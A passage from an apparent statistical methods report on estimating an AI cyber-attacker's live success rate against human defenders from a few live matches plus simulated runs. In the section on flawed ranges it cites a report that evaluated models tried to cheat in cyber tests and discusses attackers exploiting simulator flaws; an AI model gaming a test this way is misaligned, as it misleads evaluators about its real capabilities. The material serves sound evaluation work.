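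Choosing live matches for convenience therefore does not bias the estimate if the choice is unrelated to the gap and the simulated results get full weight. Suppose the simulated defender had also done worse on small networks, so that the attacker beat it 75% of the time there and 45% of the time on large ones. The gap would then be 0.25 on both. Playing live matches only on small networks would still give the correct estimate, 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, although the live matches alone would give 0.50. With a weight of 0.55 instead of 1, the estimate would be 0.42. The weight that gives the most precision can therefore leave nearly half of the selection error in place.

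If the evaluator knows each scenario's selection probability π, she can correct the error by weighting each live match by 1/π. Suppose she draws scenarios at random but makes small networks three times as likely to be drawn as large ones, and gets nine small and three large. Without weights, the rectifier averages −0.175. Counting each large-network match three times as heavily brings it back to −0.25. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, prove that intervals built on such weights reach their intended coverage in large samples, however poor the predictions are. Their results also apply to samples drawn in clusters.

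Weighting reduces precision. If outcomes vary equally on both kinds of network, the 12 weighted matches are worth about nine equally weighted ones. This follows from a formula by Demirel and colleagues for generalising a trial to a different population. Each group's contribution to the variance of the estimate is its squared share of the population, times the variance of its outcomes, divided by the number of people from it in the trial. The three large-network matches therefore contribute three-quarters of the variance. If she had played no large networks live, weighting could not help, because there would be no large-network results to weight.

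An evaluator may have live matches from one set of scenarios, such as last year's exercise, but want the success rate over a new set. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives a related method for this, which weights each measured case by the odds that a similar case belongs to the unmeasured group.

Uneven selection can help if it is deliberate. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) cites a result that the best design for estimating an average picks each case with a probability proportional to the typical size of the prediction error. The evaluator would play more live matches on the kinds of network where she expects the program to be wrong, then weight the results to correct for the uneven selection. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) lets the probabilities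 change as results arrive, provided the tester knows the ratio of each task's share of the real workload to its chance of selection, and this ratio stays below a fixed limit.

None of these repairs work if selection depends on the outcome itself. If the attacker wins one live match in three, and the organisers void half of its losses because it appeared to freeze, the remaining matches show a success rate of 0.50. The evaluator cannot tell from descriptions of the scenarios which losses are missing. Song and colleagues deliberately introduced this problem into their housing data by making expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to have a recorded price. Every method they tried gave biased results, including the analysis that ignored predictions, and stronger selection generally made the bias worse. To avoid this, the evaluator should write the rules beforehand and count every match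 that starts.

She can compare the simulated success rate in her live scenarios with the rate in the rest of the pool. A large difference would show that the live scenarios are unusual. A small difference is only weak evidence that they are typical, because the simulated rate can be the same on every kind of network, as it was in the first example (0.60).

### A program tuned on the matches that correct it

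Editing the simulated defender until it agrees with the live results makes the interval misleadingly narrow, as the earlier example of double-dipping showed. Choosing between finished programs can do the same. Suppose she tries ten programs, each of which wins or loses at random regardless of the scenario, and keeps the one that agrees with the live results most often. There is a 53% chance that the one she keeps agrees in at least nine of the 12 scenarios, as the program in the invented study did.

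This selection also biases the estimate. If the winning program agrees in exactly nine of the 12 scenarios and the attacker won four live matches, the attacker beats that program in five of them on average. But the attacker beats the program in half of the further runs, so the estimate averages 0.50 + 4/12 − 5/12, or 0.42, instead of 0.33.

Song and colleagues tested the effect of reuse by training a model on 1,000 outside examples plus the 1,000 labelled examples they later used for the correction. Their 90% intervals for the effects of income and night-time lights on house prices contained the true value only 51% and 54% of the time, and were about a third as wide as those from the labelled data alone. When they trained the model only on the outside examples, coverage stayed between 88% and 94%. With 23,000 outside examples, reusing the 1,000 did almost no harm because they made up so little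 of the training data. An evaluator who tunes a program only on a dozen live matches and reuses them for the correction runs a high risk of this error, because those matches make up all the tuning data.

The simplest repair is to hold out data. She could tune the program on six matches and compute the rectifier from the other six, but that would double the rectifier's variance. Cross-fitting uses every match for both purposes. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the method for an average, and with 12 matches it could work like this:

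1. Split the matches at random into four groups of three.
2. For each group, tune a separate version of the program on the other nine matches.
3. Run that version on the three matches it has not seen and on the further scenarios.
4. Compute an estimate for each group and average the four estimates.

For group j, the estimate is

estimate(j) = X̄further(j) + Ȳ(j) − X̄(j)

Here X̄further(j) and X̄(j) are the averages of version j over the further scenarios and over its own group, and Ȳ(j) is the live average in that group. Neither the three matches in group j nor the further scenarios influenced version j, so the two simulated averages have the same long-run value and cancel on average, leaving θ.

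Running all four versions on all 300 further scenarios would take 1,200 runs. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy costs $168, so the total would be about $200,000. Giving each version its own 75 scenarios takes 300 further runs and keeps the estimate unbiased.

Cross-fitting is harder when a person does the tuning, because someone who has watched all 12 matches cannot tune as if they had not seen nine of them. Song and colleagues warn that every stage of building the model, including the choice of settings, must use only the training groups. Automatic tuning can meet that condition. For hand-written instructions, it is safer to use live matches from an earlier study.

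Chen and colleagues also assume that the versions become nearly identical as the data grow, which justifies using the usual interval formula as if they were one program. Four versions tuned on nine matches each could differ a lot, in which case the estimate would remain unbiased but the interval might be wrong.

Cross-fitting does not guarantee narrower intervals. Zrnic and Candès used it to estimate deforestation in the Amazon from satellite images and as few as 319 field measurements, and their intervals were narrower than those from holding out part of the data or from the measurements alone. Song and colleagues had 1,000 labelled houses but only three ordinary predictors, and their cross-fitted intervals were sometimes wider than the labelled-only ones. Adding a strong predictor made them much narrower. A program can learn very little from a dozen wins and losses, so an evaluator will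 usually do better to settle on the program before the live matches.

### A correction reused for the next attacker

Live matches are so expensive that an evaluator may want to measure the simulation gap once and subtract it from the simulated results of every later model. Write b_old for the gap with the old attacker and b_new for the gap with the new one. The new attacker's live success rate is its simulated rate minus b_new, but she subtracts b_old, so

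error = b_new − b_old

Suppose the old model's simulated success rate was 25 percentage points higher than its live success rate (b_old = 0.25), and the new model wins 85% of its simulated runs. Subtracting the old gap gives an estimated live success rate of 60%. If the new model actually wins half of its live matches, its gap is 35 points and the estimate is 10 points too high. More simulated runs would measure the 85% more precisely but would give no information about the gap.

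A stronger attacker is likely to change the gap. The simulated rate cannot exceed 1, so the gap has to shrink as the live rate approaches 1. If the new attacker wins every simulated run, the reused correction gives an estimated live rate of 0.75 whether that attacker beats people half the time or nearly always. An improvement may also help more against one kind of defender than the other. An attacker that gets better at avoiding alerts gains little against a program that already missed most of them, but it may gain a lot against people. On the Swedish range, changing only the attacker's settings reversed the sign of the gap.

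The evaluator could instead assume that the program's error rates stay the same. The old paired matches gave a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.375, so the Rogan–Gladen formula from the section on prediction-powered inference gives (0.85 − 0.375)/0.625, or 0.76, for the new model. Two reasonable corrections learned from the same 12 matches therefore differ by 0.16, and in this example both are too high.

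The denominator, 0.625, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, known as Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any change in the error rates enters the estimate divided by J, so a weak program, which has a small J, amplifies the mistake. It also shows that reusing a prediction-powered correction under the same assumption turns it into the Rogan–Gladen formula, with λ equal to 1/J. For the evaluator, λ is then 1.6, almost three times the 0.55 that suits her own paired data.

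Fiedler tested reusing a correction on language models that judge exam answers. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. A correction shared between them made Gemma look 33 points worse (95% interval 19 to 49). The uncorrected judge also rated Gemma below Qwen, but by only 13 points. Separate prediction-powered corrections for each model put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

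In biology, the judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, which was a sign that a shared correction might be unreliable. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma nine points behind Qwen when the two models were practically tied. Finding no change in the judge's error rates is therefore weak evidence that reusing a correction is safe.

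A test for a change in the gap is even weaker with a dozen matches. The gap in the invented study has a standard error of about 0.125, so the difference between two such gaps has a standard error of about 0.18. Twelve new paired matches would detect a change 80% of the time only if the change was about 0.50 or larger.

The evaluator can still use old matches to tune the simulated defender or choose λ, as long as the correction comes from new paired matches. Neither the tuning nor λ then has to be right for the new estimate to be unbiased. If she can't play new matches, she could model how the gap varied across several earlier attackers and widen the new interval accordingly.

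### Wins that would not work against people

An attacker can beat a scripted defender by exploiting a regularity in the script, or win through a shortcut in the range that no human team would leave open. A score can also depend on details of the simulator that have nothing to do with security. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated network on which researchers compare defender programs. The simulator silently ignores any order to a defending agent that is still busy with its previous order, but if the ignored order was to restore a machine, the defending team still loses a point.

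The official reward tables do not mention this penalty, but it accounts for 41% of the total loss of KEEP, one of the two leading defenders, and for 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and the other, H-MARL Expert. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check that stops H-MARL Expert from sending orders to busy agents, its score fell by 146 points, more than doubling its loss, even though its actions on the network were identical at every step. The choice of scripted attacker had a larger effect. Both programs lost about six times as much against an attacker that moved faster and spent more time on actions that lowered the defenders' score.

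Paired matches can correct for a flaw in the simulated defender. If the attacker exploits the flaw equally often in the paired and the further simulated runs, the extra wins cancel, and the estimate loses only precision. Suppose a flaw randomly turns half of the attacker's simulated losses in the invented study into wins. The simulated success rate in the paired matches rises from 0.58 to 0.79, and the correlation between simulated and live results falls from 0.60 to 0.36. At the best weight, the 12 live matches then give about as much precision as 14 live matches alone, instead of 18.

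The extra wins do not cancel if the attacker finds the flaw partway through the study, for example because it keeps notes between runs or its developer trains it against the same script after the paired matches. If it then wins 90% of the further runs, the evaluator's full-weight estimate is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, almost twice the live rate of 0.33. She can prevent this by freezing the attacker, clearing its memory before each run and mixing the paired and further runs in random order.

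A flaw in the range is worse, because the attacker can exploit it in live matches too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it checked tried to break the rules in some of its cyber tests, which can make a test overstate what a model can do. If two of the four live wins came from such cheating, the attacker won only two of the 12 matches legitimately. Every method in this comparison treats the live results as correct, so it would carry the error into its estimate.

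The only defence is to read the match records. Throwing out the suspicious wins would select matches by outcome, the problem described earlier. It is better to close the shortcut and replay every match in which the attacker tried it, including the ones it lost.

### Human teams that learn or behave differently

The live success rate is defined for a particular set of human teams, but a team changes as it plays. Suppose one team plays all 12 matches and learns how the attacker plays, so the attacker's chance of winning falls steadily from 0.55 in the first match to 0.11 in the last. The average is 0.33, as in the invented study. A company facing this attacker for the first time would resemble the team in its first match, so the evaluator's estimate of 0.33 would be 0.22 too low for that company.

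She would probably not notice the decline, because at 0.04 per match it is about equal to the standard error of a trend estimated from 12 wins and losses. The simulated runs can't help, because the simulated defender starts afresh each time and does not learn.

*Bounded Reasoning* provides some evidence on how people adapt. Its 80 participants, software and IT workers recruited online, chose one point on the network to defend in each round. They were more likely to defend the same point again after a success than after a failure, while the two automated defenders showed no such pattern. People protected more data than the automated defenders in the first ten rounds, less in the next ten, and more again in the last 20.

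These differences were small, and the results overlapped at every stage. The attacker's share of random moves also fell from about 66% in the first ten rounds to 8% in the last ten. The study therefore cannot show how much of the reversal came from human learning, but the reversal does show that a gap measured in one part of a session may not hold in another.

People may also defend differently because they know it is an exercise. A team expecting an attack during a two-hour match probably watches its alerts more closely than it would on an ordinary day, so attackers would succeed less often in the exercise than in real life. But people may take more risks with a network that has no real customers. Neither the Swedish study nor Standoff compared teams that expected an attack with teams that didn't, so the size of the effect is unknown.

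No statistical method for combining the two kinds of data corrects for teams learning between matches or being unusually alert to attacks, because these errors are in the live results themselves. Using a new team for each match avoids learning but requires more recruiting. If teams have to play repeatedly, randomizing the order of scenarios at least keeps learning from being mistaken for a difference between scenarios. Hiding the timing of attacks within a longer exercise would make teams less alert to them.

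### The same model on both sides

An attacker and a simulated defender built on the same language model may have the same blind spots. The attacker might use a route that the defender never considers and the attacker would also miss if it were defending. The defender may instead be unusually good at predicting the attacker, because the two reason alike.

Researchers have measured a similar effect in language models that judge answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a judge's decision can depend on which model family wrote the answer. Judges that favour their own family are overconfident in answers from related models, and the paper proposes a method that limits this and other biases. The claim that attackers and defenders in cyber tests share blind spots has no published measurement behind it. The judging results are little help in estimating the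 size of that effect, because preferring familiar writing is different from overlooking familiar attacks.

The main danger of running the simulated defender on the same model as an attacker is a misleading comparison between attackers. Suppose attackers A and B each win 40% of their live matches, and the defender shares a model with A. If the defender overlooks what A does, A might win 70% of its simulated runs and B only 50%. Subtracting the average gap of 0.20 between simulated and live win rates would give estimates of 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B, making A look much more dangerous. Estimating the gap separately for each attacker from paired matches would remove the bias, although 12 pairs per attacker would leave wide intervals.

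The evaluator can test without live matches whether attackers do better against defenders built on their own models. She builds one defender on attacker A's model and another on attacker B's, then plays both attackers against both defenders. The effect is present if each attacker does better against the defender built on its own model than the other attacker's results would predict. With 300 runs for each of the four pairings, she would detect a difference of about 0.16 80% of the time. If she finds the effect, she would know not to rely on either defender alone, though she still wouldn't know which is closer to a human team.

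### Simulated runs that all end the same way

If the attacker wins every simulated run, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, or loses every one, the control variate and the rectifier both return the live average. Software may report an error because the formula for the best λ divides zero by zero, but the evaluator is no worse off than if she had used only her live matches.

Simulated results that are almost all wins or almost all losses are nearly as uninformative as identical results. If the attacker wins 95% of simulated runs and one live match in three, the correlation between simulated and live results can't exceed about 0.16. A set of 12 paired matches would include no simulated losses about half the time. The easy starting positions in Badithela and colleagues' robot trials caused the same problem.

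Power priors can do more harm. Suppose the attacker wins all 300 further simulated runs and the evaluator uses a discount of 0.1. With 4 wins in 12 live matches, her estimate is 35/44, or 0.80. If the attacker instead loses all 300, the same discount gives 5/44, or 0.11, and she would be almost certain that the model is below the danger threshold of 0.50. An equal mixture of the discounted prior and a flat one works much better here. Four wins in 12 live matches are unlikely under either discounted prior, so the mixture gives that prior almost no weight and produces an estimate of about 0.35 in both cases.

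Simulated results can also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the scenarios. In the audit by Rice and colleagues, 89% of the variation in KEEP's score between episodes came from its own random choices, with an interval from 72% to nearly 100%. The starting conditions of the episode explained about 11%. If a simulated defender's results on the evaluator's scenarios had that much randomness, the correlation between one run per scenario and the live results could not exceed √0.11, or 0.33. Below about that correlation, using an estimated weight makes a 12-match estimate worse. Averaging ten runs per paired scenario would raise the maximum correlation to about 0.75.

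Repeating the runs cannot help when they all end the same way, so the evaluator has to change the defender or use one of the finer scores described earlier.

The table compares the four approaches. "Adaptive priors" covers robust mixtures and other priors that borrow less from the simulated results when the live results disagree with them.

| What goes wrong | Control variate (tuned weight) | Prediction-powered inference (full weight) | Fixed power prior | Adaptive priors |
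|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live scenarios chosen for convenience | Partly corrects if the gap is constant; known selection probabilities allow full repair | Fully corrects if the gap is constant; otherwise needs known probabilities | Live results stay biased unless weighted | Live results stay biased unless weighted |
| Program tuned on the same live matches | Biased, interval too narrow; cross-fitting repairs the bias | Biased, interval too narrow; cross-fitting repairs the bias | Counts the live results twice | Counts them twice and may borrow more because the sources agree |
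| Old correction reused for a new attacker | Error depends on what has changed; new pairs repair it | Error equals the change in the gap; new pairs repair it | Old discount may assume too small a gap | Detects only large changes |
| Attacker exploits a flaw | Bias cancels if the flaw affects only the program, equally often in all simulated runs | Same | Simulated wins raise the estimate | Simulated wins raise the estimate unless the disagreement is large |
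| Human teams learn or behave differently | No correction | No correction | No correction | No correction |
| Same model attacks and defends | Bias cancels with separate pairs for each attacker | Same | Bias enters the estimate | Bias enters unless the disagreement is large |
| Simulated runs all won or all lost | Returns the live average | Returns the live average | Pulls the estimate towards 1 or 0 | Mostly ignores the simulated runs if live results clearly differ |

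## Planning a study around a dozen live matches

The evaluator can prevent most of these errors before the first live match but can repair few of them afterwards. Suppose she plans her study again from scratch, with the same pool of scenarios and enough people for about 12 live matches.

### Starting with the claim

The researcher first writes down the claim she wants to test, for example that this attacker wins fewer than half of its live matches. She also records the attacker's version, the scenarios, the human teams and the match rules, including how to count a match that crashes.

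The number of live matches a researcher needs depends on what she wants to show. Suppose the attacker's true live success rate is one in three, and she wants an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that it is below one half. The sample-size formula of Chen and colleagues, adapted to a one-sided test, gives about 50 live matches without simulated runs. With unlimited simulated runs and a correlation of 0.60 between simulated and live results, it gives about 32. Twelve live matches alone would give her that 80% chance only if the attacker's true success rate were about one in eight or lower. A dozen matches can therefore show that a weak attacker's success rate is below one half, but they will usually be inconclusive for an attacker whose rate is close to one half.

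### Dividing the budget

Let K be the cost of a live match divided by the cost of a simulated run, and let r be the number of simulated runs per live match, including the paired one. At the best weight, the variance of the control variate estimate is (σ²/n)(1 − ρ² + ρ²/r). With a fixed budget, n is proportional to 1/(K + r), so the variance is proportional to

(K + r) × (1 − ρ² + ρ²/r)

More simulated runs make the first factor larger and the second smaller. Only two terms of the product depend on r, namely r(1 − ρ²) and Kρ²/r, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

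simulated runs per live match = √(K × ρ²/(1 − ρ²))

*Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) gives the general version for any number of levels. If a live match costs 1,000 times as much as a simulated run and ρ is 0.6, the formula gives √(1,000 × 0.36/0.64), or about 24 runs per match. Compared with spending the whole budget on live matches, the variance is

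(√(1 − ρ²) + √(ρ²/K))² = (0.8 + 0.019)² = 0.67

times as large, a reduction of about a third. The invented study has 26 runs per match, which is close to the best number for that cost ratio.

Suppose an hour of a defender's time costs $100. A 15.4-hour match against a team of four then costs about $6,200, so a cost ratio of 1,000 requires simulated runs that cost about $6 each. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy costs $168, which lowers the ratio to about 37. At that ratio, the best number of simulated runs per match falls to between four and five, and the variance reduction is only 19%. The evaluator's 312 simulated runs would cost about $52,000, enough for eight more live matches. Twenty live matches would give her a more precise estimate than 12 live matches plus the simulated runs, which together are worth about 18 live matches.

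At a correlation of 0.6, simulated runs are worth buying only if a live match costs more than 9 times as much as a run. At 0.3, it has to cost more than about 42 times as much.

The formula assumes that money is the only limit. If the evaluator can recruit only 12 teams, she can't add a thirteenth match, so she may as well spend the rest of her budget on simulated runs. But beyond 24 simulated runs per match, further runs can reduce the variance by only about 2%.

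She has to guess the correlation before she has any pairs, but a rough guess is good enough for splitting the budget. If she plans for 0.6 at a cost ratio of 1,000 and the true value is 0.3 or 0.8, her variance is only about 1% higher than with the best split. A wrong guess affects her forecast of the study's precision much more.

With so few live matches, rounding can also change how many simulated runs are needed. Liang (2026), in *Recursive rounding of sample size estimation for multi-fidelity Monte Carlo*, recommends rounding the number of the most expensive trials first, then recalculating how many cheaper ones are needed to reach the target standard error. For a standard error of 0.112, the formula gives 11.6 live matches and about 275 simulated runs. If the evaluator rounds up to 12 live matches, she needs only 116 simulated runs.

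### How far simulated runs can go

By the R² rule, the number of live matches needed cannot fall below 1 − ρ² times the original number. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives the same floor for expert reviews of AI output. The table applies it to a live success rate of one in three:

| Target standard error | Live matches alone | Minimum at ρ = 0.3 | Minimum at ρ = 0.6 | Minimum at ρ = 0.8 |
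|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 22 | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.07 | 45 | 41 | 29 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 89 | 81 | 57 | 32 |

For a standard error of 0.07, she needs about 45 live matches without simulated runs and about 29 with unlimited simulated runs. With 24 simulated runs per match she would need about 30, so adding more runs would save only about one live match.

The benefit of more simulated runs depends on how well they predict the results of live matches. In one of Kim's examples, the goal is to match the precision of 100 human reviews. If the automatic ratings explain 80% of the variance in the human ones, increasing the automatic ratings from 200 to 400 cuts the human reviews needed from 33 to 25. If they explain only 10%, the same increase cuts the number from 95 to 92.

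Chen and colleagues show that, for wins and losses, the evaluator can calculate the correlation from three guesses: the live success rate, the share of live wins in which the attacker would also beat the program, and the share of live losses in which it would also lose to the program. If she guesses one in three, 80% and 60%, the correlation is 0.38, and she needs at least 39 live matches for a standard error of 0.07.

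### Simulated runs first, then a stratified draw

Next, she draws 312 scenarios at random from the pool and runs the attacker against the simulated defender on all of them before any live matches. If the attacker wins every run, she can switch to another program without using a live match, and she avoids double-dipping because no live result has influenced her choice. A run without any defender also confirms that the attacker works. Every scenario she later plays live will already have a simulated result to pair with it.

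The simulated results can also help her choose the live scenarios. In stratified sampling, researchers divide the cases into groups, called strata, and draw a set number at random from each. The attacker beat the program in 187 of the 312 scenarios and lost in 125. In proportion, 12 live matches come to seven from the first group and five from the second, which is the split that the original random draw happened to produce. Each group's live success rate then counts according to the group's share of the scenarios:

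estimate = (187/312) × (4/7) + (125/312) × (0/5) = 0.34

This equals the control variate estimate, and its standard error is also about 0.11. But the evaluator doesn't have to estimate λ, so she avoids the extra noise that can make a tuned weight worse than using no simulation.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much each step contributes. They hid the ratings in sets of AI answers that people had already rated, then revealed only those that each method requested. Every answer also had an automatic score. Dividing the answers into ten strata by score and sampling in proportion gave most of the benefit. Without the strata, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher in the eight comparisons based on human preferences, and nearly three times as high for one of 19 question-answering systems.

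Adding a correction to the stratified estimate reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, even with the best possible fixed weights. Without strata, fitted corrections reduced it by about 5% to 38%. Stratifying and correcting therefore largely use the same information. In the evaluator's study, the simulated result is the same for every scenario within a group, so a correction adds nothing once the estimate is stratified.

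When Liu and colleagues also shuffled the scores at random, the error was about the same as with no strata. A useless simulated defender would therefore do little harm, so this design is a good choice for an evaluator who doesn't know the correlation.

She should use only a few strata, though. Each one needs at least two live matches before she can estimate how much its results vary, so 12 matches allow six strata at most, and two or three are safer. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, 100 human ratings spread over 40 strata gave a less accurate estimate than 100 spread over 20.

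### Playing more matches where the program errs

Live results may vary more in some strata than in others, which proportional sampling ignores. The classical rule, Neyman allocation, accounts for this by giving each stratum matches in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* explains that if the evaluator also corrects with simulated results, the rule uses the standard deviation of the program's errors instead.

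In the invented data, the attacker lost all five live matches in the second group, the scenarios it had also lost in simulation. With an observed success rate of zero, the rule would put no live matches there, but five losses are consistent with a true rate of 0.40. If she assumes a rate of 0.10 instead, the rule suggests about nine matches in the first group and three in the second. Compared with seven and five, this split lowers the variance by about 6% if the true rate in the second group is 0.10, but raises it by about 9% if the true rate is 0.30. As with any uneven draw, she has to weight the results by group size.

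Published gains from unequal allocation are mostly small when the strata are already good:

- *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) reports a test on 25,996 school essays, of which 7,798 counted as graded by people. ChatGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ones. The variance was 2.55 times that of grading every essay by hand with a simple random sample and a correction, 1.93 times with proportional strata and 1.88 times with the best allocation.
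- Kim calculates that unequal allocation saves up to 12.9% of human reviews when automatic ratings explain 80% of the variance in one group and 10% in another. With 60% and 30%, the saving is barely 2%.
- Liu and colleagues set the allocation from the automatic judge's own confidence. The error changed by anything from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about a group of answers that people accepted only 77% of the time, so the group received 5 human ratings instead of 25.

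Active selection gives each scenario its own known probability π of a live match, and the 1/π weights described earlier correct for the unequal probabilities. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) start with the cheap rating for every case and add the weighted difference between the two ratings wherever they also obtain the expensive one. Their best π increases with the typical size of the cheap rating's error, up to a maximum of 1.

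They also derive the best single probability of playing a live match to use for all cases. If the evaluator first rescales the simulated results to predict the live ones, this probability is the reciprocal of the allocation formula, or one live match per 24 runs in the earlier example. Without rescaling, the invented program fails their test for being worth using, because its average squared error of 0.25 (three disagreements in 12) exceeds the live variance of 0.22.

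Their test on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between AI models, estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. Active selection needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 0.05, and about 50% on a version of the data containing only the easiest and hardest cases. The expensive rater was itself a language model, and the team set its selection rule using a large set of earlier comparisons between other models. Without such data, the team labelled 200 cases first, and the gains were smaller. Setting a separate selection probability for each case often did little better than using the best single probability for all of them.

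A dozen live matches are too few for a pilot like that. Pilots also make the interval less reliable. When Liu and colleagues used pilot ratings both to set the allocation and to compute the estimate, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Proportional allocation across strata is the better default unless matches against an older attacker already show where the program errs most.

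### Fixing the analysis before the first live match

Before anyone plays, she writes down the strata, the number of matches in each, the estimator, the interval and the threshold for the claim. If she plans to borrow from the simulated runs, she also fixes the discount or the prior for the gap between simulated and human defenders. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) summarises similar advice in the FDA's draft guidance, under which sponsors should state explicit criteria for success, justify their priors and work out the design's error rates beforehand.

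Borrowing also needs a reason to think the outside data are relevant. The FDA describes two diabetes drugs whose trials in children borrowed data from adult trials. Its reviewers accepted this because the disease works similarly in children and adults, although it progresses differently. The evaluator would need a comparable argument that the program and human teams stop attacks for similar reasons.

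With seven matches in one group and five in the other, there are only 48 possible combinations of win totals, so she can calculate the error rates exactly. Suppose she will accept the claim if the attacker wins at most three live matches. If the attacker's true success rate is one half in both groups, she will wrongly accept the claim 7.3% of the time, as in the earlier table for 12 matches. If it wins 80% of live matches in scenarios where it beat the program and 5% elsewhere, its overall rate is still one half, but the error rate falls to 2.7%.

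So stratifying can make her less likely to accept a false claim, but only if the program is informative. If she needs a guarantee that holds even for a useless program, she has to plan for the 7.3%.

### Reporting and the tipping point

In the report, she shows the simulated and live results separately, next to the combined one:

| Evidence | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 312 simulated runs alone | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.65 |
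| 12 live matches alone | 0.33 | 0.10 to 0.65 |
| Live matches stratified by simulated result | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |

The first row shows success against the program, and it clearly differs from the others. The last interval is widened to allow for the small sample, which removes almost all the precision gained from the simulated runs. She also compares the program's errors across kinds of scenario, because a large difference would suggest that the correction may not hold elsewhere.

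If she borrows through a prior, the conclusion may depend on an assumption that readers don't share. A tipping-point analysis finds the value of the assumption at which the conclusion changes, so that readers can judge whether that value is believable. Best, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*, applied it to an asthma drug made by their employer, GSK. The trial had 551 adults but only 25 adolescents, too few to show a benefit on their own. They used a robust mixture prior and raised the starting weight on the adult results in steps of 0.05. The adolescent interval first excluded "no benefit" at a weight of 0.70, so readers could accept the conclusion only if they thought it at least 70% likely that the drug works alike in both groups. If the adolescents on the drug had instead had 25% more attacks than those on placebo, the required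 weight would have been 0.95.

The evaluator can do the same for her claim that the attacker wins fewer than half of its live matches. With a flat prior and no borrowing, the probability that the claim is true is 0.87. Borrowing from the program, which loses 60% of its runs, lowers that probability. A discount factor of 0.064 turns the 312 runs into about 20 borrowed matches and makes the posterior almost exactly Beta(17, 17), which is symmetric around one half, so the claim is about as likely to be true as false. With any larger discount factor, the claim is more likely to be false than true.

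The tipping point is a typical gap of about 0.11 between the simulated and live rates. Someone who expects a smaller gap would conclude that the attacker probably wins at least half of its live matches. With a simulated rate of 0.60, the claim that it wins fewer than half is true only if the gap is larger than 0.10. The paired matches give an estimated gap of 0.25, about 1.2 standard errors above 0.10, which supports the claim but does not settle it.

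Borrowing is more dangerous with the tougher program, which the attacker beats in only a quarter of its runs. Suppose the evaluator will accept the claim only if its probability is at least 95%. Four live wins in 12 don't reach that threshold on their own, but they do once she borrows between six and seven matches from this program. That corresponds to a discount of only 0.02, or a typical gap of about 0.17. With the mixture prior from the earlier example, the tipping point is a starting weight of about 0.44. The claim then needs evidence that the gap is usually smaller than 0.17, because the live matches alone don't support it.

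### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| She can choose live scenarios after the simulated runs | Proportional strata by simulated result, with a weighted live average | A random draw within each stratum |
| She already has pairs from a random draw | Control variate with a cautious weight fixed beforehand | A modest correlation between live and simulated results |
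| She has no pairs | Fixed discount or a stated prior for the gap, worth fewer borrowed matches than she has live ones, with a tipping-point analysis | Outside evidence about the size of the gap |
| She has several simulated defenders | The program with the best correlation for its cost, or two or three strata based on how many programs the attacker beat | Programs that make different mistakes |

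A more realistic or expensive program isn't always the best choice. When Cowen-Breen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred one AI model's answers to another's, the costlier of two automatic raters was never the best one to use alone, because it tracked human preferences no better than the cheaper one. Their method for combining raters used 250 human-rated cases, so an evaluator with a dozen matches should use a simpler one. To compare two attackers, she should choose the program whose simulated differences between them have the highest squared correlation with the live differences, the measure that Gao and colleagues use.

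Sometimes she should leave the simulated results out of the estimate. If nearly every simulated run ends the same way, the runs add almost no information. At a correlation of 0.6, if a run costs more than about a ninth of a live match, the money is better spent on live matches. If she has no pairs and must strictly limit the risk of wrongly clearing a model, borrowing typically can't increase her power, as Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved. And if she has no pairs and no evidence about the gap, any discount she picks is a guess, so the headline estimate should use only the live matches, with the simulated rate reported beside it.
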